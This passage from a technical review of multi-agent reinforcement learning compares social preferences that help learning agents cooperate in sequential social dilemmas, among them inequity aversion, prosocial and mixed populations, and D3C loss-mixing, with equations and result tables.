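where each sum runs over the co-players j. The first penalty applies when a co-player earns more than the agent, and the second when it earns less. Hughes and colleagues liken them to envy and guilt. (They write α for μ.)

With two players, an inequity-averse agent that is ahead maximises (1 − β)R₁ + βR₂, which is the prosocial reward with α = β. An agent that is behind maximises (1 + μ)R₁ − μR₂, so it gives its co-player's reward a negative weight. The table applies the formulas to the running prisoner's dilemma. The prosocial agent has α = 0.4, the inequity-averse agent has β = μ = 0.4, and the agents with a target angle lose 2 for every 45° they are away from it.

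| Agent, co-player | Prosocial | Inequity-averse | Target 45° | Target 90° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperates, cooperates | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Defects, cooperates | 2.4 | 2.4 | 2 | 0 |
| Cooperates, defects | 1.6 | −1.6 | −2 | 0 |
| Defects, defects | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |

The prosocial agent and the agent with a 90° target cooperate whatever the co-player does. The other two do best by copying the co-player, so if both players have such a preference, the dilemma becomes a Stag Hunt. Mutual cooperation is now an equilibrium, but mutual defection remains one for every value of β or μ, because it gives both players the same payoff. A designer who chooses a fairness preference therefore still has to get the agents to the cooperative equilibrium. However, a fair-minded agent is harder to exploit than one that always cooperates, because it defects against a defector.

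In a sequential game, players seldom earn rewards in the same step, so comparing rewards step by step would make whoever has just eaten an apple appear better off. Hughes and colleagues therefore compare running totals, eⱼ(t) = k·eⱼ(t−1) + rⱼ(t), where rⱼ(t) is player j's latest reward and k is a number below 1 that makes old rewards fade. These totals replace R in the two penalties. Because a lead persists for many steps, small weights can have large effects. If k is 0.95, for instance, the penalties for a one-apple lead over everyone add up to 20β as the lead fades, so β = 0.05 is enough to cancel the apple's value. Hughes and colleagues obtained their strongest results with β = 0.05 and μ = 5. Mohamed and colleagues found that agents with a strong penalty for being ahead stopped eating apples altogether.

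Comparing rewards also causes problems when players start out unequal. Demir, Aydın and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness over Equality*, describe a prisoner's dilemma in which one prisoner serves five extra years for an earlier conviction, whatever the two of them do. The extra years don't affect what either gains by defecting, so they make no difference to prosocial agents, but they matter a great deal to inequity-averse ones. The convicted prisoner is always behind, and defecting narrows the gap by three years, so envy gives it a further reason to defect. The other prisoner narrows the gap by cooperating, and if β is above 1/3, it cooperates whatever its co-player does. A preference for fairness therefore leads the convicted prisoner to exploit the other. Demir and colleagues propose rescaling each agent's running total to between 0 and 1, using the lowest and highest values it has reached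 so far, before comparing agents.

### Prosocial agents in Stag Hunts

A single prosocial agent can be useful to its owner in a Stag Hunt, where the selfish players' problem is mistrust. Peysakhovich and Lerer write the payoffs as h for hunting together, g for hunting alone, c for foraging while the other hunts, and m for foraging together, with h > c ≥ m > g. An agent that expects its co-player to hunt with probability p prefers to hunt if

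ph + (1 − p)[(1 − α)g + αc] > p[(1 − α)c + αg] + (1 − p)m

Solving for p gives the lowest belief at which it hunts:

p\* = [(m − g) − α(c − g)] / (h + m − g − c)

Since c is greater than g, this threshold falls as α rises. Peysakhovich and Lerer assume that each agent acts on its current belief, observes its co-player's action, and adjusts its belief toward what it observed. If both agents start above their thresholds, both hunt, which raises both beliefs, so they keep hunting. If both start below, they keep foraging. Lowering either agent's threshold therefore enlarges the set of starting beliefs that lead to joint hunting, which is Peysakhovich and Lerer's theorem.

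Suppose hunting together yields 2, foraging always yields 1, and hunting alone yields −4. A selfish agent hunts only if p is above 5/6. With α = 0.5, hunting alone is worth −1.5, the average of −4 and 1, and so is foraging while the other hunts. The threshold falls to 5/12. If both agents' starting beliefs are equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, the outcomes are as follows:

| | Both above threshold: hunting | Both below: foraging | One above, one below |
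|---|---|---|---|
| Both selfish | 3% | 69% | 28% |
| One with α = 0.5 | 10% | 35% | 56% |
| Both with α = 0.5 | 34% | 17% | 49% |

In the last column, the outcome depends on how quickly each agent changes its strategy. Peysakhovich and Lerer trained pairs of policy-gradient learners on this game with various penalties for hunting alone. Making one agent prosocial improved the results almost as much as making both prosocial, but even two prosocial agents did not guarantee joint hunting. In this version of the game, no weight below 1 makes hunting dominant. A forager gets 1 whether or not its co-player hunts, so an agent that hunts alone does not help its co-player. Giving the co-player's reward more weight only makes the agent's own loss count for less.

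One prosocial agent helps less when each selfish agent has more neighbours. Peysakhovich and Lerer placed five agents on a network, where each chose one action and played it against all its neighbours. On a star-shaped network, making the central agent prosocial greatly raised the chance that the whole group would hunt, because the outer agents play only with the centre and don't need to rely on anyone else. When every agent was connected to every other, a single prosocial agent had little effect. With a payoff of −4 for hunting alone, a selfish agent with four neighbours needs to expect more than 5/6 of them to hunt, which in practice means all four.

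In their weak-link game, five players each choose an effort from 0 to 5, and each receives A times the lowest effort in the group, minus its own effort. If A is above 1, any effort level that all players share is an equilibrium, and the best equilibrium is maximum effort by all. The agents coordinated poorly on that equilibrium even when A was high and all five were prosocial. The payoffs suggest that this is because concern for the others changes the incentives very little. If two or more players are at the lowest level, no one benefits when only one of them tries harder. If a single player is lowest, it already increases its own payoff by trying harder.

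In grid games, whether one prosocial agent helps also depends on exploration. Peysakhovich and Lerer built a game in which plants yield 1 point to whoever picks them young and 2 points to both players if left to mature. Making one agent prosocial helped in this game, because random movement often leads to mature plants and the co-player soon learns to wait. It helped little in a grid version of Stag Hunt, where the stag chases the nearest agent. Early in training, the agent being chased tends to meet the stag alone and learns to avoid it before ever experiencing a joint hunt.

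### Guilt and envy in Clean Up and Commons Harvest

In the harsher dilemmas, defection pays even if everyone else can be trusted to cooperate. Hughes and colleagues trained groups of five agents in versions of Clean Up and Commons Harvest where agents can also fine each other. A fine costs the agent that imposes it 1 and the target 50. Selfish agents failed in both games. The two halves of inequity aversion then had nearly opposite effects:

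- In Clean Up, groups in which all five agents had the guilt penalty learned to cooperate, with two agents regularly cleaning large amounts of waste. The envy penalty did not increase cooperation.
- In Commons Harvest, guilt in all five agents brought a small improvement. Envy brought a much larger one, even when only one agent in five had it, because that agent fined those who took too many apples.

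Hughes and colleagues explain the difference by what each penalty makes easy to learn. In Clean Up, an agent that is ahead can shrink its lead quickly by cleaning, because cleaning makes apples grow for the others. In Commons Harvest, cooperating means leaving apples alone, and whether this narrows a lead depends on where the apples are at the time. A fine, by contrast, arrives just as an agent overharvests. In Clean Up, fining a free rider does not make cleaning more attractive.

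When Hughes and colleagues delayed the penalties, guilt no longer helped in Clean Up, and envious agents no longer policed Commons Harvest effectively. They conclude that inequity aversion works partly by giving agents an early signal. Overharvesting does its damage much later but makes rewards unequal at once, so the agent doesn't need to connect an action with a distant consequence.

Envy is a strange basis for cooperation because an envious agent benefits whenever a richer co-player loses. In a separate two-player test, Hughes and colleagues gave the poorer agent a button that destroyed the richer one's remaining apples. Envious agents pressed it even though they gained no apples. In Commons Harvest, the fines used up much of what the group had gained from restraint.

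Mohamed and colleagues compared all three preferences using a newer policy-gradient algorithm, with every agent in a group having the same one. They added each social term to the agent's own reward, used the linear form of social value orientation, and based all three terms on running totals. These are the total returns per episode, averaged over eight training runs:

| | Clean Up, 5 agents | Commons Harvest, 7 agents |
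|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 248 | 211 |
| Prosocial | 1,530 | 657 |
| Social value orientation | 1,405 | 744 |
| Inequity-averse | 964 | −1,935 |

Inequity aversion again helped in Clean Up, though less than the other two preferences did. It also left the poorest agent with 96, whereas the poorest prosocial agent got nothing, a difference the group total doesn't show. In Commons Harvest, the inequity-averse agents almost stopped harvesting or fined one another heavily. Their average was −1,935, with a margin of error of more than 4,500, so losses varied enormously between runs. This result is much worse than the one Hughes and colleagues reported. The two studies differ in the number of agents, the map and the learning algorithm, so the cause is unclear, but designers shouldn't rely on envy to protect a commons.

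### Uniform and mixed populations

Those comparisons mostly give every agent the same preference. McKee and colleagues asked whether a population with varied preferences would do better. They trained populations of 30 agents and drew five at a time for each 1,000-step episode, so an agent could not rely on meeting the same co-players. The games were Clean Up and HarvestPatch, a version of Commons Harvest in which apples grow in separate patches. Agents could again impose fines.

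For each game, they trained 12 uniform populations, four at each target angle of 0°, 45° and 90°. They also trained 80 mixed populations, in which the agents' targets had a mean between 15° and 75° and a standard deviation of about 6° to 11°. The table gives the average total return and an equality score that is 1 when all agents earn the same and 0 when one agent earns everything.

| Target angles | HarvestPatch: return | Equality | Clean Up: return | Equality |
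|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 0° | 588 | 0.90 | −10 | 0.16 |
| All 45° | 666 | 0.97 | 1 | 0.54 |
| All 90° | 1,553 | 0.29 | 564 | 0.41 |
| Mixed, average 15° | 553 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.34 |
| Mixed, average 30° | 659 | 0.94 | 2 | 0.40 |
| Mixed, average 45° | 764 | 0.95 | 6 | 0.38 |
| Mixed, average 60° | 861 | 0.91 | 319 | 0.64 |
| Mixed, average 75° | 1,168 | 0.76 | 1,939 | 0.87 |

A target of 45° barely improved results in Clean Up. This fits the arithmetic of the prisoner's dilemma, where agents that want equal rewards can stay in an equilibrium in which they all earn equally little. Agents with a target of 90° earned much more reward in total, but a few of them received most of it.

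That concentration follows from the target. An agent reaches 90° only if it earns nothing while others earn something, so the whole group cannot reach it at once. If one agent in a group of five takes everything, it misses the target by 90° and the other four hit it exactly, for a total of 90°. If all five share equally, each misses by 45°, for a total of 225°. With a target of 75°, the totals are much closer, at 135° for the unequal division and 150° for the equal one, so the penalty hardly favours inequality.

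To take account of both the total return and its distribution, McKee and colleagues compared the median agent's return. In HarvestPatch it averaged 27.8 in mixed populations and 15.8 in uniform ones, and in Clean Up it averaged 14.4 and 4.2. They interpret this as a benefit of diversity, but the design doesn't isolate diversity. Two thirds of the uniform populations had targets of 0° or 45°, which do badly in any case, and none had a target of 60° or 75°. The only average target that both kinds of population share is 45°, where their total returns are similar. A wider spread of targets within mixed populations also had little effect. It slightly raised the median return in HarvestPatch when the average target was high, and had no significant effect in Clean Up. There is stronger evidence that agents should care a great deal about others while keeping some concern for themselves.

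Within a mixed population, agents did behave according to their targets. McKee and colleagues observed one successful population in each game for 100 episodes. In Cleanup, agents with higher targets cleaned more and more often left for the river while apples were still in view. In HarvestPatch, they were more likely to spare the last apple in a patch and stayed farther from other agents, which spread the harvesting across patches.

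### Combining altruism with fairness

A prosocial reward encourages agents to produce more but ignores who gets it, while a fairness penalty can be satisfied by shared poverty. Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, which they posted in 2026, combine the two in one formula. For two players with positive rewards, and with α as the weight on the co-player, it is

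U₁ = [(1 − α)R₁^ρ + αR₂^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here α is the agent's weight on itself. At ρ = 1, this is the ordinary prosocial reward. Lower values of ρ favour equal outcomes. With α = 0.5 and ρ = 1, payoffs of 4 and 0 are worth 2, the same as payoffs of 2 and 2. At ρ = 0.5, the unequal pair is worth only 1.

In the running prisoner's dilemma example, setting ρ to 0.5 lowers the weight an agent needs to cooperate with a cooperator from 0.25 to about 0.13, and raises the weight it needs to cooperate with a defector to 0.5. Agents with weights between these two values face a Stag Hunt, as inequity-averse agents do, but a weight above 0.5 still makes cooperation dominant. Wei and colleagues used a weight of 0.7 on the co-player after trying various settings.

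Inequity-averse agents compare running totals of past reward. Wei and colleagues instead apply the formula to each player's return from the current step onwards. The result replaces the agent's own return in the policy update, so an agent that has just cleaned the river gets credit for the apples that both players eat later.

They tested the method on pairs of agents in Clean Up, with ten training runs of 50,000 episodes for each setting. In a hard version of the game, cleaning attempts failed half the time. The table shows the number of runs in which both agents cleaned at least 50 times per episode, and the total reward per step in the hard version.

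| | Both clean, hard version | Both clean, normal version | Reward per step, hard version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altruism and fairness | 9 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 0.31 |
| Inequity aversion | 2 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 0.14 |
| Shared reward | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0.18 |
| Selfish | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0.12 |

With a shared or selfish reward, one agent did all the cleaning in every run. Agents with a shared reward cleaned nearly as much in total as those with the combined preference, but earned about 40% less reward. When cleaning is this unreliable, two cleaners evidently keep the river in better condition than one.

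Wei and colleagues also varied the two settings separately. Raising the weight on the co-player increased cleaning, but at extreme weights both the work and the rewards became very unequal. Lowering ρ divided the cleaning more evenly and left the total about the same. In Commons Harvest, the combined preference yielded 0.72 per step, compared with 0.58 for a shared reward and 0.43 for inequity aversion. This is weak evidence because the comparison used only two players and one training run per method. A five-player test varied ρ while keeping each agent's weight on itself at 0.3. Values of ρ between 1 and −1 made no significant difference. At ρ = −10 the group did better, but its performance still declined somewhat during training.

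### Measuring how much weight a game requires

None of these studies measures the smallest weight that would have been enough. Willis and colleagues (2025) estimated it by extending the self-interest level to games without payoff tables. They again used reward exchange, in which each agent keeps a share s of its own reward.

They built each group by adding selfish learners one at a time, as in the Commons Harvest test described earlier, until it had seven experienced agents that had learned to play selfishly. They then lowered s in steps and continued training after each one, for 9,000 episodes of 2,000 time steps. If agents that start out selfish begin to cooperate at some value of s, cooperation is probably the only stable outcome at that value. The estimated level is the highest s at which the total reward, over five training runs, is not significantly worse than the best measured.

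| Share kept (s) | Value of a co-player's reward relative to one's own | Commons Harvest: total reward | Clean Up: total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.46 | 0.20 | 208 | |
| 0.33 | 0.33 | 295 | 3,646 |
| 0.29 | 0.40 | 540 | 4,173 |
| 0.25 | 0.50 | 510 | 4,613 |
| 0.22 | 0.60 | 524 | 4,289 |
| 0.18 | 0.75 | | 4,313 |

The level lies between 0.29 and 0.33 in Commons Harvest and between 0.25 and 0.29 in Clean Up. An agent therefore has to value each co-player's reward at roughly a third to a half of its own. For comparison, the level is 1/3 in a seven-player prisoner's dilemma where cooperating lowers an agent's own reward by 1 and gives its co-players 3 to split among them.

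The change in Commons Harvest is abrupt. In Clean Up, the groups already reached 90% of the best total at s = 0.29, so the exact threshold depends on the statistical test and on there being only five runs. Before any sharing, three agents in one Clean Up group cleaned the river at the start of an episode, left once apples appeared, and returned only when the apples ran out. After training with reward exchange, one of them cleaned full time and got its reward from its share of the others' apples.

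Willis and colleagues also trained new groups, starting with agents that had only played alone. These groups learned to cooperate at the estimated level, and did so more slowly at a slightly higher s. In both games, they did best at the estimated level rather than with a fully shared reward, possibly because an agent learns more easily when its reward depends more on its own actions. These are only the best results the learners found, and the games may allow much better ones. In Commons Harvest, seven cooperating agents collected less in total than a single agent playing alone, so all seven would have gained if six had stayed out of the way and shared the seventh's harvest.

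Reward exchange did not help in a third game, Externality Mushrooms, where total reward fell slightly as the agents shared more. The game has five players and mushrooms of several colours. A red mushroom gives 1 to whoever eats it. A green one gives 2, split among all five players, and a blue one gives 3, split among everyone except the eater. Eating a mushroom makes more of the same colour grow. Red looks like the selfish choice, since a green mushroom gives its eater only 0.4.

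To check whether this was a social dilemma, Willis and colleagues trained defectors, which mostly ate red mushrooms, and cooperators, which ate more of the green ones, then tested groups of five with every mix of the two. Their definition of a social dilemma requires that cooperating always benefit the group, but total reward was highest with one defector. Agents also generally earned more reward themselves by cooperating, since eating a green mushroom makes more green ones grow, and the eater gets a share whenever a co-player eats one of those.

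Agents that began training in a full group nevertheless ate red mushrooms almost exclusively, because the return from a green one comes many steps later and through other players' actions. Gradually adding players solved this without any sharing. A green mushroom gives a lone agent a reward of 2, twice as much as a red one, so the agents learned to eat green mushrooms before they had any co-players and kept eating them once the group was complete.

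## Learning the weights during play: the D3C algorithm

In most of the studies above, the designer searched for good weights by trial and error. D3C (decentralized, differentiable, dynamic compromise), which Gemp and colleagues posted in 2020 and published in 2022, moves this search into the game. Each agent starts out almost entirely selfish and adjusts how it shares its losses while learning how to act. No central coordinator sets the weights, and in the reinforcement learning version the agents only have to report their rewards to each other.

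### A game that better learning cannot fix

Opponent shaping gets selfish agents to cooperate in a repeated prisoner's dilemma by changing only how they learn. Gemp and colleagues change the agents' objectives instead, and they justify this with a two-player game. Each player chooses a number between 0 and 1, and the losses are

f₁ = x₁² + 1/(x₂² + κ)
f₂ = x₂² + 1/(x₁² + κ)

where κ is a constant below 1. Raising its number costs a player something and reduces its co-player's loss. Each player therefore does best to choose 0, whatever the other does, and (0, 0) is the only Nash equilibrium. With κ = 0.1, each player loses 10 there. The total loss is lowest when both choose about 0.95, which costs them 1.9 each.

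The price of anarchy is the loss at the equilibrium, 1/κ, divided by the loss at the optimum, 2 − κ. This gives 1/(κ(2 − κ)), or about 5.3 for κ = 0.1. Gemp and colleagues give it as 1/κ, or 10, which leaves out the division by the loss at the optimum. The correction doesn't affect their argument, because the ratio still grows without limit as κ approaches 0.

Opponent shaping works only if one player's behaviour affects the other's next learning step. In this game, player 2's step is proportional to −2x₂, which doesn't depend on x₁, so player 1 can't influence it. Opponent shaping relies on the cross-derivatives of the losses (how the slope in one player's number changes with the other's), and these are zero for both losses here. Predicting further ahead doesn't help either, because a player that knows its co-player will end up at 0 still does best to choose 0.

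The single-round prisoner's dilemma has the same property, since player 1's expected payoff is (1 − x) + 3y. But in the repeated game, a player can base its next move on the co-player's last one. The example is therefore a good argument against relying on opponent shaping where players can't respond to each other, but a weak one otherwise.

Mixing the losses does work here. When κ = 0.1 and both players put a weight α on each other's loss, any α above about 0.01 moves them away from 0. At α = 0.1 they settle at 0.48 and lose 3.2 each, and at α = 0.5 they reach the optimum.

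Selfish learners in this game can also tell from their losses that something is wrong. If both start at 1 and follow their own gradients, their losses fall until both numbers reach 0.95, then rise to 10. Each player's own step always reduces its loss, but below 0.95 the co-player's step increases it by more. D3C changes the weights in response to this kind of rise.

### Who hands what to whom

D3C's mixing matrix A has the same layout as the reward transfer matrix of Willis and colleagues, but it divides losses. Agent i controls row i, which determines who receives its loss, but it trains on the mixture in column i. Gemp and colleagues give an example in which agent 1's column is 0.9, 0.3 and 0.5. The table fills in the rest of the matrix with made-up shares and losses:

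| | To agent 1 | To agent 2 | To agent 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **From agent 1 (loss 10)** | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 |
| **From agent 2 (loss 4)** | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| **From agent 3 (loss 2)** | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| **Mixed loss** | 11.2 | 3.8 | 1.0 |

Agent 1's mixed loss is 0.9 × 10 + 0.3 × 4 + 0.5 × 2 = 11.2. The three mixed losses add up to 16, as the original losses do. The columns, unlike the rows, don't have to add up to 1, so some agents carry more loss than they started with and others less.

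Suppose agent 3 raises the share it gives agent 1 from 0.5 to 0.6 and keeps only 0.2. Its mixed loss falls from 1.0 to 0.8, and agent 1's rises from 11.2 to 11.4. Agent 1 now has a stronger reason to avoid harming agent 3. How much one agent cares about another therefore depends on the other agent's row.

Willis and colleagues calculate their matrix from a payoff table. D3C agents have no such table and have to find good shares by experience.

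### A price of anarchy for a single step

Ideally, the agents would choose the matrix that minimises the price of anarchy of the mixed game plus a penalty for moving away from selfishness. The penalty is −ln(Aᵢᵢ), where Aᵢᵢ is the share of its loss that agent i keeps. It is 0 for an agent that keeps all of its loss and 0.69 for one that keeps half. Gemp and colleagues set the penalty's weight to zero or nearly zero in their experiments.

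Calculating the price of anarchy means finding the worst equilibrium and the best outcome of the whole game, which is impractical for most games. Gemp and colleagues therefore define a local version that considers only the straight line between the agents' current joint strategy and the one they reach after everyone takes a gradient step. The local price of anarchy is the highest total loss at an equilibrium on this line, divided by the lowest total loss on it.

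For example, suppose both players in the game above are at 0.5, with κ = 0.1 and a step size of 0.01. One step takes them to 0.49. Both prefer lower numbers, so the equilibrium on the line between these two points is at 0.49, where each player's loss is 3.180. Each player's loss is lowest at the start, at 3.107, so the local price of anarchy is about 1.024. If they start at 1 instead, the step reduces both losses, so the equilibrium is also the best point on the line and the local price of anarchy is 1.

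To let agents estimate this quantity, Gemp and colleagues use the theory of smooth games. A game is smooth, with constants λ > 0 and μ < 1, if any two joint strategies x and x′ satisfy

Σ fᵢ(xᵢ, x′₋ᵢ) ≤ λ Σ fᵢ(x) + μ Σ fᵢ(x′)

The left side adds up what each player would lose if it alone switched from x′ to x. Let x′ be an equilibrium and x the best outcome, and write C for the total loss. Since no player gains by switching alone, C(x′) is no larger than the left side. Therefore C(x′) ≤ λC(x) + μC(x′), which rearranges to

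C(x′)/C(x) ≤ λ/(1 − μ)

The price of anarchy is therefore at most λ/(1 − μ). In a standard class of traffic games where delay rises linearly with the number of users, λ = 5/3 and μ = 1/3, so the bound is 5/2.

D3C applies the inequality to the points before and after one joint gradient step. Each agent looks for the smallest λ/(1 − μ) that fits its own losses at those two points. This small problem has an exact solution, which for a short step of size Δt is approximately

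ρᵢ = 1 + Δt · max(0, (dgᵢ/dt)/gᵢ + a small positive term)

where gᵢ is agent i's mixed loss and dgᵢ/dt is the rate at which it changes as everyone learns. The small term depends on the agent's own gradient, and it vanishes if the designer lets μ take any value below 1. The group's local price of anarchy is at most the largest of the agents' estimates. In the example, each player's loss is 3.107 and rises at a rate of 7.16, so ρᵢ = 1 + 0.01 × 7.16/3.107, or 1.023. This is slightly below the true 1.024 because the formula ignores terms of order Δt².

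The agents can estimate the local price of anarchy from how fast their mixed losses grow. But smoothness is a condition on every pair of joint strategies, and D3C checks only one pair at a time. Agents whose losses are all falling have a local price of 1 even if they are heading for a poor equilibrium.

Gemp, D3C's first author, has since co-written a critique of the price of anarchy, *Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy* (Piliouras, Gemp and colleagues, 2026). It shows that in well-known traffic games the worst equilibria are unstable, so learners almost never reach them. It also shows that the bound of 5/2 depends on how the costs are written. If x jobs on a shared machine take 2x − 1 seconds, the cost is always positive, but the −1 puts it outside the class that the bound covers. Once such costs are allowed, the price of anarchy has no upper limit. Piliouras and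 colleagues recommend measures based on how learners actually behave. Their criticism weakens D3C's stated goal more than its learning rule, which responds to losses along the agents' own path and never uses the worst equilibrium.

### Keep the weights while the loss falls

The final rule makes two changes to this estimate. It doesn't divide by gᵢ, because losses can be zero or negative, and it replaces the small positive term with a constant ε that the designer chooses. Each agent then adjusts its row by gradient descent:

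Aᵢ ← Aᵢ − η ∇ max(0, dgᵢ/dt + ε)

where η is a learning rate and ∇ is the gradient with respect to the shares in row i. With ε = 0, an agent whose mixed loss is falling leaves its row alone. If its mixed loss is rising, the agent changes its shares in the direction that slows the rise most. Gemp and colleagues call this "Improve-Stay, Suffer-Shift", after the strategy win-stay, lose-shift. It responds to the trend in the agent's loss and ignores the level, so an agent that is doing badly but slowly improving won't change its shares.

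Without the division, adding a constant to every loss does not affect the rule, but rescaling the losses does. If every loss is ten times as large, the slopes that drive the weights are also ten times as large.

The smooth prisoner's dilemma from earlier, where f₁ = x₁² + (x₂ − 1)², shows why an agent would choose to hand over some of its loss. Suppose both agents are selfish, both are at 0.25 and both are drifting towards 0. Each has a loss of 0.625, which is rising at a rate of 0.5. If agent 1 hands over a share a of its loss, agent 2 gains a reason to raise x₂. Agent 1's mixed loss then changes at the rate

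(1 − a)(0.5 − 2a)

This rate falls as a increases and reaches zero at a = 1/4, so the rule raises a. Most of the improvement comes from the second factor, which reflects the change in what the agents do. The first factor arises only because agent 1 now counts less of its own loss, so it would slow the rise even if agent 2 ignored the loss it had received.

Judging progress by the agent's original loss would avoid this accounting effect. Gemp and colleagues tried this in a prisoner's dilemma, where it worked with two players but failed with three, five and ten, so they kept the mixed loss. As a result, an agent may have no incentive to change its shares while its own material payoff worsens, if the losses it has received from others are falling fast enough.

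The constant ε matters when learning has stopped. All losses are then flat, so with ε = 0 the agents keep their shares. This is desirable at the best outcome but not at a bad equilibrium. When both agents in the smooth dilemma are at 0, handing over even a small share would make agent 1's loss fall, but the rule leaves the shares unchanged because the loss isn't rising. A positive ε keeps the rule active, so the agents can leave the bad equilibrium.

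### Testing new weights by trial

Calculating the exact gradient requires each agent to differentiate the other agents' losses. Agents in a game like Coins or Cleanup can't do this, so they experiment instead:

1. The agent changes its row slightly in a random direction and commits to the change for a random number of training rounds, between 5 and 10 in the grid games.
2. In each round, all agents play, announce their rewards, and update their behaviour using the mixtures in their columns.
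3. At the end of the trial, the agent compares its average return with the average from its previous trial.
4. If the return fell, the agent moves its shares in the opposite direction to the change it tried. If the return rose, it leaves them as they were. It then starts another trial.

Each trial changes the weights only slightly. An agent starts by keeping 99% of its reward, and in a two-player game a single trial can raise the share it gives away from 1% to at most about 1.15%. Its co-players are also learning and running trials, and the comparison can't separate their effects from those of the agent's own change, so only many repetitions can average out this noise.

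Step 4 describes the rule with ε = 0, which Gemp and colleagues used in a small game about two prey and a predator. In Coins and Cleanup, they set ε to 100. An agent would leave its shares alone only if its return improved by at least 100 per round, which is far more than it can gain in Coins. In practice, it moves away from every change it tries, and slightly further if its return fell. Because the directions are random, the constant part of these moves cancels out on average, and the shares still drift towards changes that raise the return.

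The drift is slow compared with the noise, though. At the learning rate used in these experiments, each update is about as large as the trial change, and a return that falls by 1 per round makes the update only 1% larger. The name "Improve-Stay" doesn't fit these experiments well, because the agents keep changing their shares even when they are doing well.

### Handing over losses or taking them on

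D3C agents decide who receives their losses. Gemp and colleagues also tried the reverse, in which agents decide whose losses to take on. This is closer to what people usually mean by altruism, and it conserves the total loss if the shares of each loss add up to 1. But the reversed version made little progress in their prisoner's dilemma tests, so they abandoned it.

The smooth dilemma suggests why. If agent 1 takes over a share b of agent 2's loss, starting from the same two selfish agents at 0.25, its mixed loss rises at the rate 0.5 + 0.5b − 2b². This is faster than before for any b between 0 and 1/4, so an agent that starts near b = 0 gets a signal to take on less. Taking on this share helps agent 2 but gives agent 2 no new reason to help in return. Gemp and colleagues think the approach could work in principle if an agent learned enough from a co-player's loss to reduce its own loss faster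 than the added share increases it.

Handing over a loss has the opposite effect, because it relieves the giver at once and gives the recipient a reason to help. But the recipient can't refuse, and Gemp and colleagues compare this to stealing, since giving someone a loss is the same as taking away some of their reward. In exchange, the recipient learns how its behaviour affects the giver. Gemp and colleagues suggest that such exchanges could form the basis of a market, but the agents would first need a way to negotiate and decline.

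When rewards are positive, an agent that gives away a larger share of them lowers its own mixed return immediately, before its co-players have had time to respond, so a short trial can make sharing look like a mistake. Adding a constant to all rewards changes the size of this effect and can reverse it, because an agent that shares negative rewards passes on part of its loss. The trial-based method is therefore sensitive to such constants, even though the exact rule isn't.

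### Only budget balance is guaranteed

The economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite showed in 1983 that no scheme for trade between a buyer and a seller can guarantee four desirable properties at once. Gemp and colleagues use the four as design goals and aim to satisfy them approximately:

| Property | Meaning | Position of D3C |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | The agents reach the highest total welfare | Encouraged by lowering an estimate of the local price of anarchy |
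| Budget balance | Sharing neither creates nor destroys reward | Guaranteed, because each row adds up to 1 |
| Voluntary participation | Every agent is better off taking part | Supported only by experiments and by starting agents near selfishness |
| Incentive compatibility | The resulting behaviour is a Nash equilibrium | Proved only under narrow conditions |

Budget balance is an advantage over the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism, which achieves efficiency by taxing the participants but wastes part of the gain because it has to destroy the money it collects.

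The proof of incentive compatibility covers games in which each agent's loss is convex and depends more strongly on each player's strategy separately than on interactions between strategies. In such games, for any fixed matrix, gradient learners converge to the unique Nash equilibrium of the mixed game. The agents, or their owners, may still have reason to change the matrix. The algorithm also assumes that all agents report their rewards honestly, but it does nothing to make honest reporting their best strategy.

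### Other ways to learn whom to reward

Agents can also learn weights that depend on the situation. *Learning to Share in Multi-Agent RL* (Yi, Li and colleagues, 2021) introduced LToS, a method that gives each agent two policies. A high-level policy sets how the agent divides its reward between itself and its neighbours at each time step, based on the agent's surroundings. A low-level policy chooses actions to maximise the agent's reward after sharing. Like D3C, LToS conserves total reward.

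The high-level policy in LToS is trained to maximise the whole group's reward, whereas a D3C agent changes its shares in response to its own mixed return. LToS is therefore better suited to a designer who controls every agent than to rival owners.

Yi and colleagues tested LToS in two larger environments. In the first, 20 agents look for food on a grid. Eating earns 1, and attacking another agent earns 2 but costs the victim 4. In the second, 36 agents control the traffic lights of a road network. The table gives results after training:

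| | Food: reward per step (higher is better) | Traffic: red lights per vehicle per intersection (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| No sharing | 0.66 | 0.78 |
| Fixed shares | 0.71 | 0.80 |
| Learned shares (LToS) | 0.86 | 0.58 |
| Estimated best possible | 0.95 | 0.50 |

Fixed shares helped a little in the first environment and not at all in the second. With learned shares, most traffic agents kept less of their reward during the two rush hours, when their decisions affected each other most. A single matrix that changes slowly over training, as in D3C, can't adapt this way within an episode.

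Another approach is to learn payments for particular actions. In *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2020) gave each agent an incentive function alongside its ordinary policy. The function, a neural network, takes in what the agent observes and what its co-players do, and decides how much reward to give each of them. This method, LIO, trains the incentive function in three stages:

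1. The recipients update their policies using their own rewards plus the incentives.
2. All agents play again with the updated policies.
3. Each giver adjusts its incentives to increase its own material payoff, taking account of how they changed the recipients' policies.

The second stage exists because an incentive has no effect until the recipient has learned from it. This is also why adding a "give reward" action to an ordinary learner works poorly. Giving reduces the learner's own reward in the current episode, but the benefit comes in later ones.

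Yang and colleagues prove that two LIO agents converge to mutual cooperation in a repeated prisoner's dilemma where cooperating lowers an agent's own payoff by 1 and raises its co-player's by 2. An agent becomes more likely to cooperate if the reward its co-player gives it for cooperating exceeds the reward for defecting by more than 1. Each agent gains 2 when its co-player cooperates, so it keeps increasing the difference between the two rewards it offers until the co-player cooperates.

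However, LIO doesn't deduct those incentives from the givers' own reward. It adds new reward to the game, which someone would have to supply in a real transaction. A separate penalty discourages the incentive function from giving too much, though Yang and colleagues set it to zero in the prisoner's dilemma. They report that the penalty is generally delicate to set. If it is too high, the incentives vanish before any agent has learned from them, and if it is absent, agents may give away reward needlessly.

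A LIO agent also gives incentives to benefit itself, which may not benefit the group. When Yang and colleagues paired a LIO agent with an ordinary learner, the LIO agent rewarded its co-player for cooperating and then defected itself. A LIO agent also needs to know or estimate its co-players' policies, while D3C agents need only each other's rewards. In the food game of Yi and colleagues, where the agents couldn't tell each other apart, LIO's average reward was 0.00 per step.

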